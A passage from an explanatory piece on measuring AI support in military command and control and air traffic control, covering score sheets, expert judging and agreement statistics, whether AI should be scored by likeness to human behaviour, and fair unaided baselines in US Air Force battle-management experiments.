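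- *Understanding*: the commander interprets its implications correctly.
- *Shared awareness*: successive shifts, levels of command and partners have a consistent picture.
- *Decision quality*: decisions are appropriate and correct.
- *Decision timeliness*: decisions come within the time required.
- *Synchronization*: actions and resources are coordinated.
- *Calibrated trust and oversight*: operators rely on the system as much as its performance warrants, and can override it.

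These criteria help evaluators see where performance improved or worsened. If a crew with an AI decides faster but the next shift doesn't know why a patrol moved, timeliness has improved but shared awareness has worsened, and the harm may appear hours later. But Richard and colleagues give no scales for the eight criteria and include no measure of mission success, so evaluators have to supply both.

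### A score sheet

*A Systems Engineering Approach to Metrics Identification for Command and Control* (Wilcox, 2005) recommends defining a system's goal first, then the questions that show whether the system is meeting it, and only then the measurements. For most command and control work, six measurements cover the main questions.

| Measurement | Air battle management | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
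| Time to a valid decision | Minutes from the engine trouble to a valid order | Minutes from a runway closure to a workable arrival sequence |
| Share of plans that are valid | Courses of action the crew could execute as written, out of all proposed | Reroutes that controllers could issue without creating a conflict, out of all proposed |
| Breaches of rules or safety limits | Aircraft below their fuel reserve or in prohibited airspace | Losses of separation; flights sent into closed airspace |
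| Fit with the commander's intent | Whether the port stays covered while the convoy unloads | Whether the sequence respects the arrival rate and priorities set for the day |
| Adaptation | How far, and for how long, the patrol falls below minimum strength | How far, and for how long, delay exceeds its limit after the closure |
| Mission outcome | Hostile aircraft that reach the port; cargo unloaded | Flights landed, minutes of delay, diversions |

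**Time to a valid decision.** Faster decisions are usually less accurate, so CCRP recommends stating a minimum accuracy whenever analysts measure speed. Requiring a *valid* decision sets that minimum. The clock should start at the event, because people can lose time before they notice it. Suppose one crew notices engine trouble after one minute and decides five minutes later, while another notices after six minutes and decides two minutes later. The second crew looks faster if the clock starts when each crew notices the trouble, but it took eight minutes from the event, two more than the first crew. If a crew reaches no valid decision by the deadline, evaluators should record a failure and keep the run in the results, because dropping it would make a crew that often fails look quick.

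To score a plan's validity, evaluators need a written test that the plan passes or fails. Under the Army Command and Control Evaluation System, which CCRP describes, a plan is good if the force can execute it without changes beyond the contingencies it already contains, and if it stays in effect for its intended life. The US Air Force used a comparable standard, "viable and tactically valid", in its battle-management experiments. The Army's test could penalise a crew that sensibly drops its plan when the enemy does something new. Evaluators can avoid this by judging validity against what the crew could have known when it issued the plan, and scoring later changes under adaptation. Richard and colleagues point out that agentic systems can produce quite different results from identical starting data, so evaluators also need to run an AI tool several times on the same scenario.

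In air traffic control, the main safety breach is a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than both the horizontal and vertical minimums. En route, these are commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Losses of separation are far more common than collisions, so a trial is more likely to record some. Evaluators should note how close the aircraft came and for how long, since a brief breach at 4.9 miles is much less serious than one at half a mile.

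**Fit with intent.** A plan can pass every check on fuel and timing and still defeat its purpose. For example, the crew could fill the gap with fighters taken from directly above the port and leave the convoy exposed. Eggenhofer-Rehart and colleagues define a plan's accuracy as how well it matches the commander's intent. Wilcox asks whether other units are carrying out that intent. Evaluators should score the plan and its execution separately, because a sound plan may reach the pilots in a garbled form.

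**Adaptation.** NATO's *C2 Agility* counts an organisation as successful if its performance stays within acceptable bounds, and judges a lapse by how far performance goes outside them and for how long. Suppose an airport sets a limit of 15 minutes' average delay, and a runway closes. With one team, delay rises to 25 minutes and stays there for ten minutes. With another, it rises to 18 minutes and stays there for 40. Multiplying the excess by its duration gives 100 and 120, so the first team scores slightly better. But an airport where waiting aircraft run short of fuel after 20 minutes would prefer the second. Reporting the size and duration as well as their product is safer.

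An experiment in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* shows how such measurements can conflict. Experienced military operators watched for vehicles through the cameras of three drones. In one condition, a team of three shared the drones, and in the other, one operator controlled all three with software aids. The team missed 1% of the vehicles entering the area, compared with 3% for the single operator. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to stabilise the mission, compared with 3.5. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm a missed vehicle would do. The number of operators changed along with the software, so the experiment can't isolate the software's effect.

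Some evaluators deal with such conflicts by weighting each measurement and adding up the results. CCRP notes that decision-makers like having a single index, but warns that simple addition makes the restrictive assumption that the value of one measurement doesn't depend on the others. In safety-critical work it often does. A fast decision is worth nothing if it puts two aircraft on a collision course, yet in a weighted sum, speed can make up for the breach. A better method is to set a limit on breaches and compare speed and delay only among teams that meet it. If evaluators still want an index, they should publish its parts and show whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the ranking.

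### Why more valid plans can be worse

Scoring teams by their number of valid plans can mislead, because planning tools can produce many options in seconds but someone has to check each plan before using it. Suppose team A offers 10 plans, of which 5 are valid, team B offers 40, of which 12 are valid, and each check takes four minutes. Team B has more than twice as many valid plans, but checking all its plans takes 160 minutes, compared with 40 for team A.

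If every plan that the checker picks up has the same chance of being valid, the average number of checks needed to find a valid one is 1 divided by the share that are valid:

- Team A: 1 ÷ (5/10) = 2 checks, or 8 minutes
- Team B: 1 ÷ (12/40) = 3.3 checks, or about 13 minutes

Working through a fixed list without repeats is slightly quicker, because removing each failed plan raises the share of valid plans among those left. The average times are then 7.3 minutes for team A and 12.6 minutes for team B. The gap matters most when there is a deadline. A crew with 12 minutes can check three plans, and will find at least one valid plan about 92% of the time with team A's list and about 67% of the time with team B's.

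The result depends on how long each plan takes to check and on the order of the list. If software could check each plan in a few seconds, team B's longer list would add almost no time and would give the commander more to choose from. If team B's tool put its best plans at the top, the crew might find a valid one on the first try. Evaluators can capture both effects by measuring the time the crew takes to reach a valid decision. They should report the number and share of valid plans to explain that time.

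NATO similarly concludes that each extra option adds less value than the one before, and that an organisation with too many can become indecisive, slow or prone to error. One valid plan may also be much better than another. Evaluators need the mission outcome or expert judges to assess that difference, because the number of plans and the time taken don't show it.

### Scoring by expert judges

A computer can check fuel and separation, but a person has to judge whether a plan fits the commander's intent. CCRP acknowledges that the quality of decisions is hard to assess objectively except through outcomes, and names expert judgement as one alternative. The quality of experts' scores depends on the procedure used to produce them.

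Judges who are asked only to "rate this plan from 1 to 5" may each apply their own standard. A written scale ties each score to something the judge can find in the plan. For intent, a plan could score 0 if it leaves the port uncovered, 1 if it leaves a gap of more than five minutes, and 2 if it keeps the port covered throughout. Judges should first practise on plans from outside the trial, discuss their disagreements and improve the wording. They should then score the real plans separately.

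**Hiding the source.** Judges who know that a plan came from an AI may mark it down out of distrust, or up out of enthusiasm. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an experiment in which some pairs of participants were told that their third teammate, a human, was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, those participants tended to ignore the teammate and sent them terse messages. The experiment was about teammates rather than judges, but it gives a good reason to hide a plan's source from judges.

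To hide the source of each plan from the judges, someone outside the panel can put all the plans into the same format, remove phrases typical of the software, and shuffle them. Evaluators can then ask the judges to guess the source of each plan. If they guess much better than chance, the plans still reveal their source. Judges who watch a live crew talk to a screen will know the crew is using AI, so they should instead score the crew's orders afterwards from an edited log.

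**Two or more judges, and a measure of their agreement.** Suppose two judges each mark 80 of 100 plans as valid, and they agree on 82 plans. That sounds impressive, but two judges who each passed 80% of plans at random would agree on 68: 64 that both passed and 4 that both failed. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judges achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance: (0.82 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.44. The criteria probably need more work.

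Kappa can mislead when nearly all plans are valid. If two judges each fail two plans out of 100 but pick different ones, they agree on 96 plans, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Evaluators should therefore also report raw agreement, and include enough bad plans to test whether the judges can recognise them. For a scale with several steps, weighted kappa treats a one-step difference as less serious than a three-step difference.

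Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. CCRP distinguishes *reliability*, whether a measurement gives consistent results, from *validity*, whether it captures what it is meant to capture. Judges often come from the same units and schools as the operators, so they may share the operators' habits. If everyone there learned to send replacements from the nearest patrol, all the judges may reject an AI's plan to send them from a more distant patrol with more fuel. They may also overlook a risky shortcut in a human plan because they take it themselves. Adding more judges from the same school would raise confidence in the score without removing the bias.

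Evaluators can reduce this problem by basing criteria on consequences, such as fuel on landing or minutes without cover, rather than on usual practice. A judge who rejects a plan should have to name the rule it breaks or the harm it would cause. The objection "We don't do it that way" is worth recording, because an unfamiliar plan can confuse the people who must carry it out, but it should not make a plan invalid. When judges reject a plan without naming a harm, evaluators can test it in a simulator. Counting how often plans match what experts would have done measures similarity to human behaviour, so it can't show that a plan is better than the experts'.

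### When outcome and coordination scores diverge

One group of researchers spent years on crews in which a computer program replaced a human member. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, reported on a project that had started in 2011. Crews of three, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft on reconnaissance missions. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the main experiment, in which crew members communicated by text in sessions of about six and a half hours. It had three conditions:

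- *Control*: three novices.
- *Expert*: two novices and a human expert as pilot.
- *Synthetic*: two novices and a synthetic pilot, which was a computer model of human thinking.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, reports that crews with the synthetic pilot matched the all-novice crews in overall performance. Both did worse than crews with the expert pilot. An evaluator who looked only at this score and compared the synthetic pilot only with novices would have concluded that replacing the human pilot did not reduce performance.

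Measures of how the crews worked gave a different result. Good crews *push* information, meaning they send it before anyone asks, and crews with the synthetic pilot did this less. In another study using the same task, they also took longer than all-human crews to respond to changes and tended to process targets more slowly. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote crews, reports that teams with a synthetic member scored significantly lower on a test of how well they recognised and dealt with unexpected events together. It attributes this to the synthetic agent's failure to anticipate what others needed.

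According to *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, crews with the artificial agent communicated more rigidly, and this rigidity led to worse performance when they met unexpected obstacles. A trial of only routine missions could therefore have shown equal outcomes and missed this weakness. The coordination scores gave evaluators a reason to test the crews under harder conditions.

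Even so, better coordination scores don't guarantee better results. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming*, another study of three crew types, assumes that coordination and performance are not linearly related. A crew may struggle if its routine never varies or if it has no routine at all. Team members' own impressions are even weaker evidence. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, an experiment by McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) with a simulated emergency-response task, how well participants felt their team shared an understanding did not predict the team's performance. The all-human teams also scored lower than the mixed teams, the opposite of what the aircraft crew results might suggest.

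### Good decisions with bad results

Scores based on outcomes need many scenarios, because luck can make a good decision end badly or a poor one succeed. An experienced commander may object to such scores for this reason. The objection is correct for a single event, so stories about one storm or one battle are weak evidence. Suppose that a careful crew succeeds in 80% of scenarios and a careless one in 60%. If each flies one scenario, the careless crew will succeed while the careful one fails 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). If each flies 25, with luck independent from one to the next, the careless crew will finish ahead only about 4% of the time.

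When more scenarios would be too expensive, evaluators can separate the quality of a decision from luck by saving the simulation's state when the order is given and running it forward 50 times with different weather and enemy moves. If the order succeeds in 45 runs, it was probably a good one, even if it failed in the crew's own run. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. If the simulated enemy always attacks from the north, an order that leaves the south open will look better than it is.

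Luck can also distort judges' scores, because a judge who knows that a fighter ran out of fuel will easily see warning signs in the plan. Evaluators should therefore show judges only what the crew knew when it made the decision, and stop the recording before the result.

The opposite objection is that process scores reward teams for looking competent. A crew can brief clearly, follow every procedure and still lose the port. CCRP's stated purpose for measuring C2 is to find out how much it improves the mission, and it gives process quality no value apart from that. If teams with low process scores keep succeeding over many varied and difficult scenarios, the process score is probably wrong. This could easily happen with an AI, which may reach good plans by steps that no manual describes. But a trial will seldom include rare disasters, so repeated breaches of fuel or separation limits should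 still count against a team even if it keeps succeeding.

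## Whether AI should be scored by likeness to human behaviour

The score sheet for command and control measures what a plan achieves, so an AI can do well on it with plans that no operator would have written. Some evaluators also want the AI to behave like a trained person, and expert judges may reward this without intending to. That is a reasonable thing to want in an operations room, where people have to work beside the AI and answer for the result. But "human-like" can mean quite different things:

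- *Passing for a person*: an observer can't tell the AI's behaviour from a human's.
- *Agreement with experts*: the AI makes the choice that experienced operators would make in the same situation.
- *Recognisable technique*: the AI solves problems by methods its colleagues know, even when a particular colleague would have picked another one.

Suppose two aircraft are on crossing tracks at the same altitude, and nine controllers in ten would turn the eastbound one to pass behind the other. An AI that turns the northbound aircraft instead makes a different choice from most experts but uses a technique they all learned. Another AI might keep all aircraft just as far apart by slightly changing the speeds of four of them, a method nobody watching would recognise. Either AI could fail to pass for a person because it gives instructions in an obviously synthetic voice.

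### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In its usual modern form, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) repeats an old objection that the test measures "humanity" rather than intelligence. He adds that a machine may fool a judge because the machine is good or because the judge is bad. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper mostly blamed the judges. According to Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people".

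A defence-training study shows how testing whether AI appears human can miss differences in performance. In *Quantification of Game AI Performance for Junior Leadership Training*, Barlow and Rowlands investigated whether a corporal could learn to lead by commanding AI soldiers in a military simulation. With more than 40 participants from the Australian Defence Force, they compared nine-soldier sections under three arrangements: people controlled every soldier, a person led eight AI soldiers, or AI controlled the whole section, including the leader. Their measures included the ratio of losses on each side, rounds fired, time to complete the mission and which roles suffered casualties.

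Human observers then watched replays of the missions in a "group Turing test" and tried to identify which arrangement each replay showed. Several did no better than chance, and even the best made many mistakes. Yet the measurements differed significantly between all three arrangements, so an evaluator who relied on the observers could have wrongly concluded that the sections were interchangeable. Human-led AI sections generally measured closer to the all-human sections than to the all-AI ones. But closeness doesn't measure which section fought better, since a section that lost fewer soldiers than the human one would also count as different.

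Training is still the best reason to make an AI pass for a person. A pilot who practises against an opponent that never tires or misjudges a distance may learn to beat tactics that no real enemy uses. The AI is standing in for someone in these exercises, so it needs to behave like them. Evaluators should then compare it with the people it represents, because an AI that behaves like a convincing Australian corporal may be a poor model of an enemy corporal. They should also check what the trainees learn. If corporals who practised with AI soldiers go on to lead human sections as well as corporals who practised with people, it matters little whether an observer could have spotted the AI.

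### Agreement with experts

Agreement with experienced operators is easy to measure. Evaluators record what the operators did in 100 situations, give the AI the same situations and count the matches. But this method treats the operators' choices as correct, even when they were mistakes.

Suppose experts face 100 situations, each with one right option and one wrong one, and choose correctly in 80. An AI that copied them exactly would agree with them all 100 times and be right 80 times. An AI that chose correctly 90 times would agree with the experts at most 90 times, and only 70 times if it made its ten mistakes where the experts were right. Ranking the two by agreement would therefore put the less accurate AI first. Experts may also perform worse than evaluators assume, as in a US Air Force test where only a small share of the human crews' plans were valid.

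Hernández-Orallo sorts tests by what happens to the score once a machine reaches the human level. The table lists his four types, with an example of each from control work.

| Type | Beyond the human level | His example | Example from control work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The score can't go higher, because people define the right answer | The Turing test | Share of conflicts solved as an instructor would solve them |
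| Projectional | The score keeps rising, but its units mean little | Points in Pac-Man | A weighted index of speed, delay and workload |
| Transitional | Evaluators can make the cases harder | Photographs with added blur | The same sector with more aircraft |
| Universal | The outcome never depended on human opinion | Whether a patient develops brain cancer within five years | Whether aircraft lose separation |

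His Pac-Man example shows why a higher score isn't always informative. An AI reached the game's maximum of 999,990 points, and the best human player scored an estimated 266,330, but nobody can say what it means to be almost four times as good at Pac-Man.

Human judgement doesn't limit most of the measures on the score sheet, but it does limit the score for fit with the commander's intent, because human judges assign it. Hernández-Orallo would give more of the judging to machines, partly because human judges are biased and can't keep up as tasks become more complex. Machine judging makes sense for checking whether aircraft stayed apart. But a program that learned to judge intent from commanders' past verdicts would miss what the commanders missed, so it would be faster but still limited by human judgement.

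The AlphaDogfight Trials showed that an unfamiliar method can win. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA had eight teams' AI pilots fight each other in simulated F-16s, at close range and with guns only. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It relied on head-on gun attacks, which the pilot's training rules forbid because two jets flying at each other can collide. Scoring the AI by its agreement with instructors would have counted these attacks as errors.

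The instructors' concern was reasonable, however, because a collision in the simulator hurt nobody and the AI knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot often doesn't. The result is good evidence that agreement with pilots doesn't predict who will win, but weak evidence that head-on attacks are wise in real flight. DARPA later moved to real flights in a modified F-16, the X-62A, which manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 in 2023 with safety pilots aboard. In such flights, evaluators can protect the pilots by setting a minimum distance between the aircraft and counting every breach, without requiring the AI to attack the way a person would.

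Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, object to scoring AI by its likeness to human behaviour for a different reason. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people, but they put more weight on keeping human labour relevant and less on making AI cooperative. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together, as in the joint condition. In an earlier passage quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), Brynjolfsson made the economic argument that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, whereas machines that extend what people can do create more value.

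An air force or hospital choosing a system can disagree with this view of the economy and still use joint evaluation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson point out that this method can measure an AI's helpfulness and interpretability directly, so evaluators don't have to assume that a human-like system has these qualities. But their argument doesn't establish how human-like an AI should be. A machine can replace a person without resembling one, as automatic lifts replaced lift operators, and a very human-like AI might be an excellent assistant. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they are still preparing their own tests, so there is little evidence from these yet.

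### Whether controllers accept advice like their own

An air traffic controller who can't tell what an AI will do next has to watch it closely. If the AI solves conflicts the way the controller would, its advice should be easier to understand and quicker to check. Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested this idea in a series of experiments, beginning with a European project called MUFASA.

Sixteen air traffic controllers solved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator, and later faced disguised versions of the same conflicts with what they believed was automated advice. Some of the advice was a replay of their own earlier solutions. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, and responded to them faster. But they rejected 61 of the 256 replays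 (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, so an AI that copied each controller perfectly would still have had almost a quarter of its advice rejected.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They had 14 Swedish controllers solve the same conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way each time, but only because the researchers allowed several definitions of "the same way". For example, sending aircraft A behind aircraft B and sending B in front of A are different instructions, but the aircraft end up in the same position relative to each other. An evaluator will count these as a disagreement if they compare instructions, but may count them as a match if they compare flight paths. Anyone who reports an agreement score needs to say which definition they used.

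The controllers then received advice that matched either their own style or a colleague's different but acceptable solution. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that didn't (66.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whether or not it matched. Some participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate may reflect politeness or a wish to get on with the task.

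The experienced controllers also saw some advice labelled as coming from a controller and some as coming from automation, although the solutions were the same. They rated the advice labelled as human as somewhat safer and closer to what they would have done themselves. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that ratings of likeness can depend on who the raters think wrote the advice. Evaluators who collect such ratings should hide the source, as they would when judging the quality of a plan.

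### When the optimised advice seemed more familiar

The later MAHALO project used machine learning to produce the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and later excluded two because of faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received three kinds of advice on two of the conflicts: one based on their own habits, one based on the group's, and one from a model that ignored both and looked for the best solution by fixed criteria. The researchers also varied how much the display explained.

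One measure was how much controllers changed the AI's target separation. The table gives the average change for the first conflict, in nautical miles.

| Simulation | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Italian controllers made the smallest changes to the optimised advice. The Swedish averages showed the opposite pattern, but the pairwise differences were not statistically significant. In the second Swedish conflict, controllers clearly preferred both personal and group advice to optimised advice.

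For the first conflict, the optimised Italian model gave its advice early and targeted a separation of 6.6 nautical miles, while the Swedish one gave its advice later and targeted 10.7 miles. Controllers generally responded better when the proposed distance was close to the one they preferred. Those in Italy rated the optimised advice for the first conflict as more like their own solutions than the "personal" advice. The personal models were based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their approach.

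Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results support the narrower claim that controllers like advice that leaves the separation margin they're used to. A supplier could meet that preference with an adjustable separation setting and leave the rest of the solution to the optimiser, as the researchers suggest. Fuller explanations didn't reliably raise acceptance. Controllers who preferred a different margin tended to change the advice more once they could see its target margin, which is a sensible use of an explanation.

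None of this shows that advice matching the controller's own solutions improves how traffic is managed. If the AI proposes exactly what the controller would have done and the controller accepts it, the team does no better than the controller alone, apart from any time saved. Matching advice is most dangerous when it repeats a controller's mistake, because controllers are unlikely to catch an error they would have made themselves. Westin and colleagues accept the criticism that matching can reproduce human errors. They suggest that an AI could start with familiar solutions to build trust and later introduce better ones, which would make likeness a temporary aid to training.

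Evaluators can test predictability directly instead of inferring it from likeness. They can pause the simulation before the AI acts and ask the operator which of four plausible actions it will take. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so an operator who is right 80% of the time understands the AI fairly well, even if they would have chosen a different action in every case. An AI that always slows the aircraft furthest from the airport may be unlike any controller but very easy to predict. An AI that copies one controller's habits can be harder for other controllers to predict. Westin and colleagues note that controllers hand traffic over to each other and need to understand what their colleague was doing, which is harder if each of them has a personalised AI.

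### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Outcomes can't settle every choice. Suppose a medic has one seat on a helicopter and two badly wounded soldiers. One is more likely to survive if flown out, and the other will suffer more by waiting. Experienced medics may disagree about whom to take without either making an error. Such cases have no correct answer, so a natural solution is to ask the AI to decide as a trusted person would.

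DARPA took this approach in its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022 with battlefield triage. Its researchers set out to identify the attributes that guide trusted decision-makers, then build algorithms whose choices reflect the same attributes. They planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a matched algorithm, an unmatched algorithm and humans, without saying which was which, and ask which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

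Hiding the source is a strength of this design, given how the Swedish controllers responded to labels. But willingness to delegate measures trust, and medics who are wrong about which wounds can wait could trust an algorithm that makes the same mistake. Evaluators should first separate out the cases that evidence can settle. If survival data clearly favour one option in 14 cases out of 20, they should score those 14 by the data and use likeness only for the other six.

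For those six, evaluators also need to decide whose judgement the AI should match. An average of many medics could produce a set of priorities that none of them holds. It's better for the person accountable for the decisions to state their priorities in advance, for example that the chance of survival comes before pain relief. Evaluators can then check whether the AI follows them. This is the same test as fit with the commander's intent, and a novel solution can pass it.

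### Rules written for people

Laws and procedures often describe what a competent person would do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is a minimum, so a car can meet it while braking sooner than any person could. A car that faithfully imitated drivers would fail it because it would also copy the tired and distracted ones.

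The standard is hard to quantify because crash statistics cover all drivers, careful or not. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to write the principles. Evaluators in other fields will have the same problem if they promise that an AI will be "as safe as a competent operator". They need to define who counts as competent and measure how safely those people work.

Driving like a human also matters because other road users rely on it. A driver following a car expects it to keep moving through an empty junction. If an automated car stops there for no visible reason, it may cause a collision behind it even if it breaks no rule. Evaluators can measure this by recording how often other drivers have to brake hard or swerve.

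Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, has applied human standards to AI air traffic controllers. NATS, which handles much of the UK's air traffic control, gives new trainees a five-month basic course that follows the regulator's requirements. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the course's practical exams for two AI agents. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths.

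Each agent controlled a simulated sector alone in three half-hour exercises. Instructors graded four competencies and explained their grades in writing, and a separate assessor reached the overall verdicts below. The grading left out radio communication and "human factors", which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience, so the agents didn't have to seem human.

| Agent and date of exam | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
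|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk's developers revised it between the two rounds using the assessors' comments. For example, the first report found its plans too short-term, so they changed it to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. Written reasons were more useful than a count of matches with an instructor's choices would have been, because the developers could learn from them what to fix.

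Both agents failed on safety even though neither let any aircraft lose separation. The course teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no others follow. If one aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude, an AI could clear it all the way up because it has calculated that the two will just miss each other. A trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the paths were clear, which keeps the two apart even if a pilot responds slowly or the wind changes.

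The instructors' objection is about safety rather than a preference for human methods. The technique they teach protects against events that didn't happen in those three exercises, so the separation results don't show its benefit. Evaluators could test for this protection directly by copying the simulation after each instruction, running it forward with different winds and pilot delays but no further instructions, and counting how often aircraft came too close. An AI that kept aircraft apart by an unfamiliar method would pass this test.

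The grades for controlling are harder to interpret. Hawk scored higher than Falcon in the first round, although neither reached the required standard. Carvell and colleagues explain that instructors recognised more of Hawk's techniques, while Falcon was more likely to seek highly optimised paths than orderly, repeatable ones. Orderly traffic may be easier for a colleague to take over, or the instructors may have preferred what they had taught. To find out, evaluators could have controllers take over from each agent at random moments and measure how long they need to understand the traffic and how many errors they make.

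The instructors did at least grade AI as consistently as they graded people. In a separate exercise, at least seven of them graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, although at 0.59 instructors could still disagree considerably about a particular run. The instructors could also share a bias, since they teach at the same college.

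Other work in the project combines several kinds of assessment. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that calculates scores automatically and lets qualified controllers question an agent, intervene and replay its decisions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes that instructors review another agent's solutions for operational acceptability, human-likeness and strategic appropriateness. Recording human-likeness separately lets evaluators see whether it is connected with safer traffic or easier takeovers. If they add it to the total score, a high rating for human-likeness could offset poor planning.

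### A working test

Before scoring an AI on its likeness to human behaviour, evaluators should ask what would go wrong if it did the job equally well in an unfamiliar way. The answer determines whether likeness is a goal, a limit on acceptable behaviour, or a stand-in for something they can measure directly.

| Reason for wanting likeness | How to treat it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plays an opponent or teammate in training | Goal | Similarity to the people it represents; what trainees learn |
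| Evidence can't settle the choice | Goal, among options that meet safety limits | Fit with priorities the accountable person stated in advance |
| Law or procedure sets a human standard of care | Limit | Safety compared with competent people; breaches of rules |
| A person may have to take over | Limit | Time and errors at takeover |
| Operators must know what the AI will do | Measure directly | Share of its next actions they predict correctly |
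| Operators must be willing to use good advice | Measure directly | Acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice |

A judge might object that no controller would resolve a conflict with small speed changes to four aircraft, as the AI did. Evaluators should first ask whether the objection would stand if a respected controller had proposed the same plan. If it would, the judge should name the harm, as for any rejected plan. The harm might be that four pilots have to comply instead of one, or that the next controller may struggle to see why everyone is slowing down. Evaluators can test for both by having one pilot respond late and handing the traffic to a new controller halfway through. If the aircraft stay apart and the new controller copes, the plan should get full marks, even if it looks odd.

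## Setting a fair unaided baseline: the US Air Force battle-management experiments

The gain over the human depends as much on the unaided score as on the joint score. If a crew scores 80 with an AI, the gain is 10 points if the crew scores 70 without it and 30 points if it scores 50. Evaluators can therefore make a tool look better without improving it, and can easily do so by accident, if they make the unaided work harder than it would be on duty.

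A fair baseline shows how well the organisation would do the work if it didn't adopt the AI. Evaluators need to fix six things:

| What to fix | What is fair | A common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | People qualified for the job, in the numbers and mix of specialisms that would do it in service | Generalists stand in for a specialist crew |
| Training for this task | Practice with the scenario and simulator until scores stop improving | The unaided run is also the first practice |
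| Usual tools | The software, checklists and reference tables people have on duty | Evaluators leave out a planning aid |
| Information | The same facts, in a form people can use | The AI gets cleaned data and people get raw documents |
| Time | The same deadline, counted from the same event | The clock stops when the software produces a plan, before anyone has checked it |
| Stress | The same workload and interruptions | Only the unaided crew has other tasks to juggle |

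The joint condition should match the baseline on all six, but matching isn't enough. Suppose evaluators give a crew trained in air operations a problem about ships, once with the AI and once without. The conditions match, but the result measures how much the AI helps people who don't know ships. The AI may help the crew much less in their ordinary work.

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) show how hard these conditions are to meet. In each two-week sprint, software teams build tools for part of a battle manager's work, and serving battle managers try them in a simulated fight. The Air Force has released headline results but few details, so the public evidence is mostly press releases and interviews.

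### DASH 1: people first, then people with tools

For the first sprint, in 2025, four industry teams and one military team wrote software that recommends how a crew could respond to something on the battlefield, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training. They then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software, and their average decision time fell sevenfold.

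This is a real comparison between the unaided and joint conditions, and the unaided crews kept their usual tools. But decision time is the only joint result with a published figure. The other results describe the software alone, which responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone, produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors at about the same rate. The published results don't show whether crews made more or fewer errors when they used the software, and if they decided faster by accepting bad recommendations, it made their performance worse.

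The fixed order of the phases is another problem, because by the second phase the battle managers had practised in the simulator and knew the kind of scenario to expect. Suppose a crew takes 14 minutes per decision in the first phase, and practice alone would cut that to 8. If the crew takes 2 minutes with the software in the second phase, it is seven times as fast as in the first phase, but only four times as fast as it would have been with practice alone.

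The order could also hide some of the software's benefit, for example if the crews were more tired in the second phase or the second set of scenarios was harder. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold fall, but the published figures don't show how much it contributed. A crossover design, in which half the crews start with the tool, can separate the tool's effect from the effect of order.

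### DASH 2: the software's speed and the crew's speed

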